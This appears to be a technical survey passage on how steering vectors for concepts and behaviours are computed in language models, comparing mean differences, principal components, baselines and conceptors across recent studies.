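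In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) used the first principal component instead of the average. For concepts such as happiness, they put different scenarios into a template that ends with words like "The happiness of the scenario is", and recorded the hidden state at the last token. For behaviours such as honesty, they told the model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest person, followed both instructions with the same statement, and recorded the hidden state at every token of the statement. As in the ELMo experiment, the recorded word is the same at both poles.

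Choosing answers with a truthfulness direction found this way gave the right answer to 57% to 61% of questions designed to provoke common misconceptions, averaged over three LLaMA-2 chat models. Choosing the answer that the model rated most probable was right 32% of the time.

Zou and colleagues cite Mikolov and Bolukbasi as early evidence that training produces meaningful structure in vectors. Their method seems to draw more on that work than the citation suggests, since taking the first principal component of pair differences is very close to what Bolukbasi and colleagues did in 2016. In their appendix, Zou and colleagues also use a word pair as a simple baseline, taking "Love" minus "Hate" as the direction for how pleasant a situation is.

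### Two ways to compute the direction

The mean difference takes four steps:

1. Write *n* pairs of texts that differ in the concept.
2. Run the model on each text and record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token, giving h⁺ᵢ and h⁻ᵢ for pair *i*.
3. Average the differences: v = (1/n) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ).
4. To measure the concept in a new text, project its hidden state onto *v*. To steer, replace each hidden state *h* at that layer with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

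The version by Zou and colleagues starts from the same hidden states:

1. Subtract the two hidden states in each pair and scale the difference to length 1.
2. Make sure that about half of the differences run from positive to negative and half the other way.
3. Compute the first principal component of the differences.
4. Use a few labelled examples to decide which end of the component is the positive pole.

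The second step protects against the centring error by making the average difference close to zero. Zou and colleagues reverse every second difference for behaviours, and for concepts they pair the texts at random, which also makes the order random. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) multiplies each difference by a random +1 or −1. The software library *EasySteer* (2025) offers two variants. One subtracts each pair's midpoint from both hidden states, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did. The other applies the analysis to differences that all run from negative to positive, which avoids the error only if the analysis doesn't subtract their mean.

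*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compares the mean difference with the first principal component in an idealised case where every pair has exactly the same difference, v\*. The mean difference recovers v\* exactly, while the first principal component is undefined because identical vectors have no variance. This criticism is fair when all the differences are taken in the same order and the analysis subtracts their mean. If half the differences are reversed, the input is v\* and −v\* in equal numbers, so all the variance lies along v\* and the first component recovers that direction too.

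The paper also objects that the first component of the hidden states is whatever varies most, which need not be the concept. This objection also applies to random pairing. If *h* and *h′* are two hidden states drawn at random, the covariance of *h* − *h′* is twice the covariance of *h*. Without the scaling to length 1, the first component of random differences is therefore the same as the first component of the hidden states.

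When Zou and colleagues used only a handful of examples, a small fraction of their runs did much worse than average, which they attributed to the first principal component picking up superficial features. They also found that pairing works better when the two texts are alike in everything except the concept. So for someone with labelled pairs, the mean difference seems the better default here, as it was for word embeddings.

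### The parts of a prompt difference

The difference between two hidden states can be written as a sum of four parts:

h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ = concept + pole word + answer token + other content

Anything identical in both texts, such as the template, should mostly cancel within each pair. Averaging over pairs affects the four remaining parts differently.

| Part | Example | What averaging does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
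| Concept | cheerfulness | keeps it | |
| Pole word | the token "happy" instead of "sad" | keeps it, if every pair uses the same two words | use several words per pole, or record a later token that both texts share |
| Answer token | "Yes" instead of "No" | cancels it, if the answers are balanced | balance them |
| Other content | happy texts mention more parties | keeps whatever leans the same way in most pairs | match the texts by topic |

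The pole word is easy to overlook. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, built directions from 100 pairs such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", varying the subject and recording the last token. The subjects cancel, but the last token in every pair is "happy" in one text and "sad" in the other. Adding more pairs of this kind would not remove that difference.

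Their experiments suggest that the vectors contain much more than the word. They added vectors computed from text to the hidden states of image tokens in models that generate both text and images. In one model, UniAR, these vectors had on average 84% as much effect on images as vectors computed from images. A vector that only made the word "happy" more likely would presumably have little effect on an image.

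The left–right pair mostly failed, and Lucy and colleagues likewise found east–west and right–left among their least consistent axes. They suggest that such concepts are hard to learn from text alone. This may be partly because the opposite words appear in similar contexts. Almost any sentence about something on the left would read just as well with "right".

The last row of the table is the hardest to check because the researcher may not know what the other content is. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by adding an irrelevant topic with a known direction *u* to data from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. It then measures the cosine between each steering vector and *u*. Since *u* is known, subtracting the projection on it gives an ideal vector for comparison. The paper's own method does not require *u* to be known. It keeps the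 part of the difference that lies in directions where the target class varies a lot and a typical other class varies little. Anyone building a direction could run a similar test, for example by adding sentences about baseball to most of the texts at one pole and checking how far the direction turns.

### Yes and no

The answer token causes a problem that affects one recipe and not the other. Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, studied personality questions in which the matching answer is "Yes" for half of the pairs and "No" for the other half. They write each difference as

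δᵢ = ±t + bᵢ

where bᵢ is the behaviour and *t* is half the difference between the vectors for "Yes" and "No". The sign is plus if "Yes" is the matching answer and minus if "No" is. It depends on how someone worded the question and has nothing to do with the behaviour.

Suppose the behaviour is (1, 0) in every pair and *t* is (0, 3). Half of the differences are then (1, 3) and half are (1, −3). Their average is (1, 0), which is the behaviour. But the squared projections average 9 on the answer direction and 1 on the behaviour, so the first principal component is the answer direction, with 90% of the total squared length. Reversing half of the differences doesn't change this, because the squares stay the same.

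If the answers aren't balanced, the average suffers as well:

| Pairs where "Yes" matches | Average difference | Its cosine with the behaviour | Cosine of the first component with the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 60% | (1, 0.6) | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 80% | (1, 1.8) | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | (1, 3) | 0.32 | 0.32 |

Differences from a real model show the same pattern. For each of six personality traits, Nguyen and colleagues connected 700 differences from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by the shortest network of lines. Cutting the longest line split them into two groups of exactly 350, the same groups at all 32 layers. The groups differ mainly along the answer direction, which contains almost no information about the behaviour. Nguyen and colleagues studied only the mean difference, but by the arithmetic above, a principal component analysis of such data could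 easily return the "Yes" minus "No" direction.

The last step of the recipe shows when this happens. In the balanced example, the positive and negative texts have the same average projection on the first component, so labelled examples can't show which end is positive. A researcher who still wants to use the component can average the differences separately for the two kinds of question, halve the gap between the averages to estimate *t*, and remove *t*. Templates that end in the same words at both poles avoid the problem.

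*AMBISTEER* (Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to contradict this result. The researchers wanted models that answer questions about images to respond to ambiguous questions by asking for clarification or covering several interpretations. Their pairs differed only in the final answer letter, A or B. In early layers, projections on the mean difference separated A from B. By layers 20 to 24, the projections separated the two kinds of response with at least 99.2% accuracy, but separated the letters no better than chance.

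However, this test checks for separation only along the mean difference. The letters can still be clearly separated in a perpendicular direction, as Nguyen and colleagues found for "Yes" and "No". So the hidden states can encode the answer token even when the mean difference doesn't reflect it.

### Correct answers and preferred answers

Balancing removes a confound only if the researcher knows about it. When the pairs contrast correct with wrong answers, an obvious possible confound is the model's own preference, since a good model usually gives the correct answer a higher probability. In *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether directions for correctness reflect this preference instead. They measured the preference for an answer as the total probability of all the continuations that lead to it.

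In one experiment they trained linear probes only on pairs of *wrong* answers, labelling the more probable answer in each pair as positive. On a set of science questions, the probe for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still scored the correct answer highest 78% of the time, compared with 50% for a baseline that used the answers' average log-probability.

In the steering experiment, Yu and colleagues averaged the differences between correct and wrong answers and added the resulting vector to a small Gemma model. Steering raised the probability of whichever answer was already more likely by more than it raised the other's, even when the more likely answer was wrong. This happened on questions about both social bias and safety.

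A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose each difference is **k** + **p** when the model prefers the correct answer and **k** − **p** when it prefers the wrong one, where **k** stands for correctness and **p** for preference. If the model prefers the correct answer in 80% of the pairs, the average is **k** + 0.6**p**. On a question the model gets wrong, **k** favours the correct answer and 0.6**p** favours the wrong one, so the vector favours the wrong answer overall if 0.6**p** has the larger effect.

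Yu and colleagues also built one vector from 80 questions where the model preferred the correct answer and another from 80 where it preferred a wrong one. In a plot of the first two principal components, the two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, even though both were computed as correct minus wrong. This is weaker evidence than the steering result, because such a plot can exaggerate the opposition. For example, if **k** is (2, 0) and **p** is (0, 1), the two vectors are (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine is 0.6. But the differences vary only along the second coordinate, so the plot would show the vectors at +1 and −1, as if they were exact opposites. The cosine in the full space is a better measure.

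One remedy is to choose the pairs so that the model prefers the correct answer in exactly half of them. Averaging then cancels the preference, as it does "Yes" and "No". If the remaining vector has no effect on the model's answers, it may have contained little correctness to begin with.

### Word pairs as counterfactuals

The informal argument for subtracting is that if two texts differ in one respect, their difference should represent it. In 2024 Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch gave a more exact account, which treats a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same. "King" and "queen" are then a pair of counterfactual outputs, the words the model would produce if the person were male or female, respectively.

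The account rests on how a language model chooses its next word. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, write the probability of word *y* after text *x* as

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

where f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is an output vector for the word, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. In the ratio of two words' probabilities, the sum cancels:

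log [ p(queen|x) / p(king|x) ] = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king))

The difference between two output vectors therefore measures how strongly a text favours one word over the other. As with skip-gram, this measure is the logarithm of a ratio, but the ratio now compares the probabilities of two possible next words in one context. If the differences woman–man and actress–actor are parallel, a single change to the hidden state shifts both choices together.

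However, the ordinary cosine between such differences depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose we double the first coordinate of every output vector and halve the first coordinate of every hidden state. All the dot products f(x)·g(y) stay the same, so the model behaves as before. But the output directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), which were perpendicular, become (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine of 0.6.

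Park, Choe and Veitch replace the dot product with one that does not:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Σ⁻¹ b

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vocabulary's output vectors. Doubling a coordinate changes Σ as well, and the two changes cancel. Computing this product amounts to whitening the vectors and then taking the ordinary dot product. They chose it so that concepts which can vary independently, such as a word's gender and its language, come out perpendicular.

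The same formula connects measuring with steering. Adding Σ⁻¹**a** to the final hidden state changes the log-ratio for a second concept **b** by **b**ᵀΣ⁻¹**a**, which is zero if the two concepts are perpendicular in the new sense. In principle, then, steering one concept doesn't affect another that is independent of it. Kindness and goodness aren't independent, so steering one may still change the other.

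The account applies most directly to the last layer and to concepts that show up in a single next word, which honesty usually doesn't. Liu and colleagues extend the idea to concepts that no single word pair captures. They argue that the final hidden state for a text *x* is approximately a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of terms log p(z|x), where each *z* is one value of a concept, such as past tense. Subtracting one text's hidden state from another's removes the fixed vector and every concept that is equally probable in both, leaving only the concepts whose probability changed. This supports using counterfactual texts, which Liu and colleagues use as a reference for testing other methods. It also explains why the difference still contains correlated content, since a text that makes "happy" more probable will often make "party" more probable too. Their proof assumes that the text almost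 completely determines the concepts, which short prompts like "Love" hardly do.

### Context, layer and position

Word embeddings have one vector per word and one layer, so they are little help in deciding where to take the difference in a language model. That choice can matter as much as the choice of pairs. Nguyen and colleagues steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model towards conscientiousness by adding mean differences at different layers. The conscientious answers had an average probability of 52% when the differences were added at layers 21 to 23, and 85% at layers 33 to 35.

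Accuracy also depends on the token at which the direction is read. Zou and colleagues used a direction to judge which of two scenarios was happier, then repeated the test after adding a misleading hint from the user about the answer. In the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model, accuracy at the last token of the prompt fell from 79.2% to 67.8%. At the token "happiness", earlier in the same prompt, it fell only from 76.5% to 74.6%. The model prepares its reply at the last token, so the activations there presumably reflect the hint more strongly.

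Context, however, can matter less than one might expect. When Lucy and colleagues replaced every occupation in their Wikipedia sentences with "person", the word was closest to similar poles whether the sentences were about sport or government. Differences appeared only after they compared each result with the word's typical position. Much of a hidden state evidently still comes from the word itself, which is another reason to record the same word at both poles.

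The biggest change from word embeddings is that a researcher can add the direction to a running model and observe the effect. This test would have revealed the problem with the correctness vector even if the vector had ranked answers perfectly. A vector can also separate responses well but have little effect when added to a model. The vectors of Riedler and colleagues separated the two kinds of response almost perfectly, but adding one of them to a Qwen model raised the rate of clarifying questions only to 3%. Telling the model in the prompt to ask for clarification gave 44%, and doing both gave 92%.

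### When steering is reliable

A steering vector can work on average and still fail on many inputs. Braun and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition to 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. They measured how far steering moved the model towards the answer that matched the behaviour. The average effect over all behaviours was positive, but steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

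Braun and colleagues found that the cosines between the individual training differences and their average predicted how well steering worked. When these cosines were high, steering had a larger effect and fewer questions moved the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports the same for every measure of steering success it used. Word embedding research uses the same check for parallel differences, and these results are evidence that it also predicts what a direction does in a language model. Braun and colleagues tested only one model, using multiple-choice questions.

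The failures can't be due to having too few pairs. Braun and colleagues found that vectors from different samples of 200 to 500 pairs had cosines above 0.99 with one another. Averages can be this similar even when the individual pairs differ a lot. If the difference vectors of any two pairs have a cosine of 0.3, the averages of two separate sets of 250 have a cosine of 0.99, but a typical difference vector has a cosine of only 0.55 with its own average. More pairs would make the average more precise but no better suited to individual questions.

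Stability also doesn't show that a direction is the right one. Braun and colleagues built vectors from the same questions with seven prompt formats, such as ones with added instructions or worked examples. The vectors steered about equally well, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. In word embeddings, a cosine of 0.07 between two directions for one concept would suggest that at least one of them was wrong. In this experiment, both vectors can change the output as intended, so a model may have several nearly unrelated directions that promote the same answers.

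The length of the difference between positive and negative examples is a poor guide to how well steering will work. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between the two. Braun and colleagues did find that better-separated behaviours were easier to steer, but they measured the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within them. By that measure, a long difference does not separate the groups well if the examples within them are scattered just as widely.

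For yes-or-no questions, the answer direction needs to be removed from the differences before their agreement is used as a test. In the example with (1, 3) and (1, −3), every pair contains the same behaviour, but each difference has a cosine of 0.32 with the average because the answer token adds a component of 3 or −3. Removing that component raises every cosine to 1.

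## Choosing what to subtract

A concept direction depends on both the texts that express the concept and the baseline subtracted from them. For most of the directions described so far, the baseline is the opposite pole, as in happy minus sad. Researchers also use neutral text, or an average over many concepts or texts. Changing the baseline can turn the direction by a large angle even if the happy texts stay the same.

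### One pole, three baselines

Suppose hidden states have two coordinates, pleasantness and emotional intensity. The average hidden state is *n* for neutral text, *p* = *n* + (3, 1) for happy text and *q* = *n* + (−2, 1) for sad text. Happy and sad text are both more intense than neutral text.

| Subtraction | Result | Content |
|---|---|---|
| happy minus sad, p − q | (5, 0) | pleasantness alone |
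| happy minus neutral, p − n | (3, 1) | pleasantness and some intensity |
| sad minus neutral, q − n | (−2, 1) | unpleasantness and some intensity |
| midpoint of happy and sad, minus neutral | (0.5, 1) | mostly intensity |

Subtracting the opposite cancels intensity because both poles have it, just as subtracting one antonym from the other cancels their shared contexts. Subtracting neutral text keeps intensity, so the happy and sad directions are 135 degrees apart instead of 180. In the last row, intensity makes up 80% of the squared length, so that direction mainly represents emotional text in general.

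Which of these directions to use for happiness depends on the task. Intensity helps to tell happy messages from neutral ones, so it may be worth keeping for that purpose, but it isn't needed to tell happy messages from sad ones.

The third baseline is an average over many concepts. It makes no difference to the direction whether that average includes the concept itself. If happy text makes up a share *s* of the average, then

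p − average = (1 − s)(p − average of the rest)

so including it only shortens the vector. With happy and sad alone, the average is their midpoint, and happy minus the average is (2.5, 0), the same direction as happy minus sad. With a longer list, the result depends on what else is in it. If the list also has two very unpleasant emotions, both at *n* + (−5, 3), the average moves to *n* + (−2.25, 2). Sad minus the average is then (0.25, −1), a direction towards calm and slightly pleasant text.

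The baseline also sets the length of the vector. Happy minus sad is exactly long enough to turn average sad text into average happy text. Adding it to text that is already happy gives *n* + (8, 1), far beyond ordinary happy text. This may be why *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* found that mean differences worked well on negative examples but often did harm on examples already at the positive pole.

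### When the opposite is missing or only negated

Some traits, such as speaking like a pirate, writing fantasy, or writing science fiction, have no opposite.

A common way to avoid this problem is to tell the model not to show the trait. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes 240 trait vectors, for traits such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", made by subtracting responses to instructions that discourage the trait from responses to instructions that encourage it. A model told not to be dramatic might write ordinary prose, which makes the baseline close to neutral text, or unusually flat prose, which makes it closer to an opposite. The study had responses scored for how strongly they expressed the trait, which confirms that the two sets differ but doesn't show whether the discouraged responses are closer to neutral text or to an opposite.

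A negated prompt still names the concept. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic compared how its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 processes statements about feeling an emotion and statements about not feeling it. In early layers, the emotion's vector was similarly active at the emotion word in both. By the late layers, its activity had dropped to near zero in the negated statements but stayed strongly positive in the others. Subtracting "not happy" from "happy" in an early layer would therefore cancel much of the happiness signal. In a late layer, it would work more like subtracting neutral text, because near-zero activity means that happiness is absent, not that sadness is present.

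Neutral text avoids both problems but has its own style. Suppose the happy texts are stories and the neutral ones are encyclopedia entries. Suppose also that a third coordinate represents storytelling, with a value of 6 for the stories and 0 for the entries. Happy minus neutral is then (3, 1, 6), which has a cosine of only 0.47 with the intended (3, 1, 0). The neutral texts therefore need to be stories too, preferably about the same events.

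### Subtracting an average

Subtracting nothing at all works badly because a model's hidden states have a large part in common, whatever the text is about. Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, write a hidden state as

x = αf + b + v

where **f** is the behaviour of interest, α is its strength, **b** is the shared offset and **v** is everything specific to one text. Averaging over many texts with the behaviour removes most of **v** but leaves **b**. Their remedy, mean-centring, is to subtract the average hidden state over a sample of general training text, which is an estimate of **b**.

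They tried it on story genres with GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019. Before the subtraction, the vectors for fantasy, science fiction and sport all pointed most strongly to the same five words: "unthinkable", "enormous", "massive", "immense" and "fateful". Afterwards, the fantasy vector pointed to words such as "enchanted" and "magical", and the sports vector to "victorious" and "cheering".

They also used average hidden states to make another early model, GPT-J, perform six simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. At one middle layer, mean-centring raised the average accuracy from 29.2% to 45.7%. Most of the gain came from two tasks, capitals and translation into French. Mean-centring didn't help at every layer, and the size of the offset didn't predict where it would help.

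Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that subtracting an opposite may also remove **b**, if unintentionally. The algebra supports this, because **b** cancels in both happy minus sad and happy minus neutral. General text is useful as a baseline mainly when there is no opposite and no matched neutral text.

Sofroniew and colleagues subtract a narrower average to get their emotion vectors. They had Claude write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions, with 12 stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the hidden states from the 50th token of each story onward, then subtracted the average over all the emotions. This removes the topics, the storytelling style and whatever all the emotions share.

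In a second step, they computed the principal components of hidden states on emotionally neutral transcripts, took enough of them to explain half the variance, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors. They used the neutral text to find irrelevant directions rather than as a baseline. Removing those directions reduced fluctuations from token to token, but their main findings were the same without this step.

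The resulting vectors match human judgement fairly well. Their first principal component, which explains 26% of the variance, correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are, and the second, which explains 15%, correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. The 171 vectors add up to zero because each is a difference from their common average. They can show which emotion a text expresses, but they are less suited to showing whether it is emotional, because the subtraction removed what all the emotions have in common.

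### Averaging over close relatives

The average to subtract can also be taken over a few concepts that a model might confuse with the intended one. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) does this for single words such as "bank". It prompts the model to guess a word from clues. For "bank" the clues might be money, finance, teller and account, and for the contrasting word "treasury" they might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. The shared clues keep the topic fixed, and the vector is the difference between the average hidden states.

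The vector from "treasury" to "bank" worked well where the model would otherwise have written "treasury", but where it would have written "lender", the output drifted to some other financial word. Wang and colleagues therefore built five vectors for each target word, each with a different contrasting word, and averaged them. The table shows average scores over 15 target words. A language model scored the completions of Llama 3.1 8B from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the target.

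| Sentences that call for | One contrasting word | Five contrasting words |
|---|---|---|
| the target word | 1.28 | 1.46 |
| a contrasting word | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| a related word not used in the vector | not tested | 0.59 |
| an unrelated word | 0.18 | 0.23 |

The second row understates the improvement, because the averaged vector was tested on sentences for all five contrasting words, while the single vector was tested on sentences for only one word.

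The five vectors for a target had cosines of about 0.3 to 0.4 with one another, which Wang and colleagues interpret as similar but still different directions. The similarity is weak, since two differences with the same target would have a cosine of 0.5 even if all three words had unrelated vectors of equal length. The measured cosines are probably lower because the target's clues change from one contrast to the next. By the earlier formula for averaging pairs, if the differences have a cosine of 0.35 with one another, averaging five of them raises the cosine with the shared direction from 0.59 for a single difference to 0.85.

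They also tried the old word-embedding method of subtracting the words' token embeddings, and added the result to the same layer. This scored only 0.43 on the first kind of sentence and disrupted the text much more. In one example, a sentence about moving public reserves ended at the bank of a river. The comparison is somewhat unfair because they used the layer and strength that suited their own vectors. However, they report finding no setting at which the embedding differences worked well.

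The same approach worked for behaviour. The vector for refusing harmful requests contrasted "refusal" with "comply", "explain" and "roleplay". It raised the score on harmful requests from 0.46 without steering to 1.66, compared with 1.36 for Contrastive Activation Addition. On harmless requests, where refusing is a mistake, it scored 0.28 and Contrastive Activation Addition scored 0.58. This suggests that using several contrasts makes a vector more selective, but the two methods also use completely different prompts, which may explain the difference instead.

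### An operator built from both poles

A vector pushes every text the same way. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, wanted instead to strengthen whichever sentiment a text already had. They pooled the hidden states of 100 positive and 100 negative sentences and computed a conceptor, a matrix that Herbert Jaeger had developed for another kind of neural network:

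C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

Here *R* is the average of **x**ᵀ**x** over the sentences' hidden states **x**, written as row vectors, *I* is the identity matrix, and α is a setting. If the sentences have an average squared projection of σ on one of the main directions of *R*, the conceptor multiplies a hidden state's projection on that direction by σ/(σ + α⁻²). With α = 1, it keeps 90% of the projection where σ is 9 and 10% where σ is 1/9. This never changes the projection's sign, so multiplying by a further factor above 1 can push states with positive and negative projections in opposite directions.

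They steered a small Gemma model and measured how often the response expressed the prompt's own sentiment more strongly than the unsteered response did.

| Method | Positive prompts | Negative prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive minus negative | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Negative minus positive | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| Conceptor | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues conclude that the conceptor is balanced across the poles. But 0.48 is about what one would expect if the conceptor had no consistent effect on negative prompts. The 0.16 is consistent with subtraction working as intended, since positive minus negative is supposed to make text less negative. A user who picks the sign to suit each prompt would score 0.64 and 0.72, averaging 0.68, against 0.62 for the conceptor. The conceptor's advantage is that the user doesn't have to know which sign to pick.

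In their main experiments, they compare the conceptor with a vector they call DiffMean. That name usually means positive minus negative, but their version is the average of both poles minus neutral text. It corresponds to the last row of the first table in this section, where the vector was mostly intensity. On 500 new sentiment prompts, the conceptor scored 0.68 and their DiffMean scored 0.56. This fits the worked example, but it is not evidence against subtracting the opposite, because their DiffMean doesn't do that. They also tried adding the average of both poles without subtracting anything. In 58% of configurations, this made responses more than twice their normal length, usually through repetition, compared with 30% when they subtracted neutral text.

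They also found that the ten main directions of the pooled hidden states contained at least 95% of the squared length of the positive-minus-negative vector in the Gemma models. The ten main directions of either pole alone contained only about 10%. They infer that the conceptor can do anything that adding the vector can do, and more.

Much of this result follows from the construction. The difference between the two averages is a weighted sum of the 200 hidden states, so all the directions together must contain 100% of it, whatever the sentences are about. The ten main directions don't have to contain all of it, but pooling the two groups adds variation along the line between their averages. Suppose hidden states have thousands of coordinates, each with a variance of 1 within each group. Positive sentences average (10, 3) on the first two coordinates, negative ones average (10, −3), and both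 average 0 on the rest. The pooled average squared projections are then 101 on the first coordinate, 10 on the second and 1 on each of the others, so the ten main directions contain all of the difference, (0, 6). In the positive sentences alone, the main direction is (10, 3), which contains 9/109, or 8%, of the difference, and the other nine add almost nothing.

This example reproduces both figures with a single sentiment direction, so the figures aren't evidence that sentiment needs more than one. They show that the poles are far apart relative to the variation within each pole, which isn't guaranteed. The contrast between pooled and single poles was weaker in a Qwen model and for political leaning.

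A conceptor that contains the direction also can't do what adding a vector does. In the example, if a state's projection on the second coordinate is zero, multiplication leaves it at zero, while adding a vector would change it. At α = 10, the Gemma conceptors' multipliers add up to between 196 and 198 on average, out of a maximum of 200 for 200 sentences, so such a conceptor keeps nearly everything in the sentences, including their topics. The steering experiments also tried much smaller values of α.

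*The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) reports a more careful comparison, which measures from the midpoint of the fitted data and limits the number of directions. At every strength tested, a conceptor fitted to both poles with 20 directions increased the average margin by which a linear classifier recognised each pole. With one direction, it succeeded in 10 of 30 conditions. Conceptors fitted to a single pole succeeded in 2 of the 30 with one direction and 7 with 20. Using both poles therefore seems to help with this task, at least when a classifier reads the hidden states directly.

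### Reversing the sign

Researchers often build one direction for a trait and reverse its sign to get the opposite trait. For example, *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) built directions for the Big Five, a standard set of five personality dimensions, from 200 pairs of high-trait and low-trait examples. To give a model low conscientiousness, the paper subtracted the direction for high conscientiousness.

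If the baseline is the opposite pole, as it was here, the reversed direction leads from one pole to the other. If the baseline is neutral text, reversing the happy direction gives (−3, −1), while sad minus neutral is (−2, 1). The two are 45 degrees apart, and the reversed vector would make text unpleasant but flat. If the baseline is an average over many emotions, reversing the happy direction leads away from happiness but not specifically towards sadness.

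Reversing the sign also forces the two traits to have opposite side effects, at least as measured by the angles between directions. Li and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the conscientiousness direction pointed away from refusal. Its reverse, the direction for low conscientiousness, therefore had to point towards refusal, regardless of how careless text actually relates to refusal.

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONA*, built a separate vector for each of the ten poles, so they could test this. Their unsteered Qwen model gave unsafe responses to 25.3% of harmful prompts. Steering towards one pole at a time changed that share, in percentage points, as follows:

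| First pole | Change | Opposite pole | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| inventive | +4.5 | consistent | −4.8 |
| outgoing | +1.2 | solitary | −1.3 |
| compassionate | −1.2 | self-interested | +0.6 |
| dependable | −0.4 | careless | +3.8 |
| nervous | −4.2 | calm | −0.3 |

The first two rows are close to what sign reversal predicts. In the last row, sign reversal predicts +4.2 for calm, but the model was already very calm, so steering could not make it much calmer.

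### Do opposite poles point in opposite directions?

Measuring the cosine between two separately built poles seems the obvious test, but the baseline alone can produce almost any answer. If all the vectors involved are equally long and otherwise unrelated, the expected cosines are:

| Subtracted from each pole | Expected cosine |
|---|---|
| the other pole | −1 |
| the same neutral average | 0.5 |
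| the average of 171 concepts | −0.006 |
| a different neutral average for each pole | 0 |

Feng and colleagues found strongly negative cosines between the vectors for opposite traits and took them as confirmation that the traits are opposites. Their vectors resemble the case in the first row of the table. The negative prompt for "consistent" is a request for innovative and unconventional answers, which describes the other pole, "inventive", so the vector for "consistent" had to point away from "inventive".

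The emotion vectors are better evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues also found negative cosines between emotions such as joy and sadness, which subtracting the average of 171 emotions is unlikely to produce by itself. But a negative cosine here shows only that the two emotions lie on opposite sides of the average emotion. In the worked example, happy and sad are exactly opposite when measured from their midpoint, and still 135 degrees apart when measured from neutral text.

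Two directions for opposite traits can have a positive cosine if both include the same large change. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained 24 copies of a Qwen model, each towards a different trait, and measured how each copy's hidden states had shifted from the original model's on 50 neutral prompts. The cosine was positive for all 276 pairs of directions, ranging from 0.09 to 0.84, largely because every direction included the same general effect of training. The worked example also gives a positive cosine if the shared coordinate is 4 instead of 1. Happy minus neutral is then (3, 4), sad minus neutral is (−2, 4), and their cosine is 0.45.

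Hunter and colleagues then removed the shared part. Traits that their analysis of behaviour predicted to be opposites, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, still had directions no more opposed than those of random pairs. These traits aren't dictionary antonyms, and training a model is very different from contrasting prompts, so the result may not apply to happy and sad. But it does show that traits can produce opposite behaviour without having opposite directions.

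*Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a pattern closer to the worked example. Positive and negative emotions form two separate arms in language models and in recordings of human brain activity, where neutral emotions lie near the point at which the arms meet. The bend between the arms may be partly an artefact. In the brain recordings, the distance between two emotions is based on how accurately a classifier tells them apart. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, and this limit compresses the largest distances, which can bend a straight scale into an arch.

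### Are the two signs equally strong?

Even a direction that runs straight from one pole to the other can have unequal effects. Feng and colleagues had a language model score responses from 0 to 100 for each trait:

| Vector | Subtracted | No steering | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 |
| dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 |
| nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 |
| outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 |

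The model's scores for calm and dependable can hardly rise because they start near the top of the scale, and its score for nervous can't fall far because it starts near the bottom. Starting position doesn't explain the score for outgoing, which starts near the middle but rises by 40 points and falls by only 22.

The asymmetry also depends on the prompts used to test the vector. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) describes steering a model with a vector for how much it prefers a task. At first, lowering the preference seemed two to three times as effective as raising it. In a more balanced sample, this was true only when the model chose between two harmless tasks. When at least one task was harmful, the effects were nearly equal. Giving the model an evil persona also made it much easier to raise its preference for a harmless task.

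Side effects also depend on the sign. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's text became incoherent sooner and more abruptly when steering strengthened a trait than when it suppressed one. Those vectors used neutral prompts as the baseline, so suppression moved the model towards ordinary text, at least at first. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), weak steering with some concepts slightly improved a Gemma model's score on a test of general knowledge. Reversing the sign removed some of these gains and turned others into losses. Testing one sign for safety therefore does not show that the other is safe.

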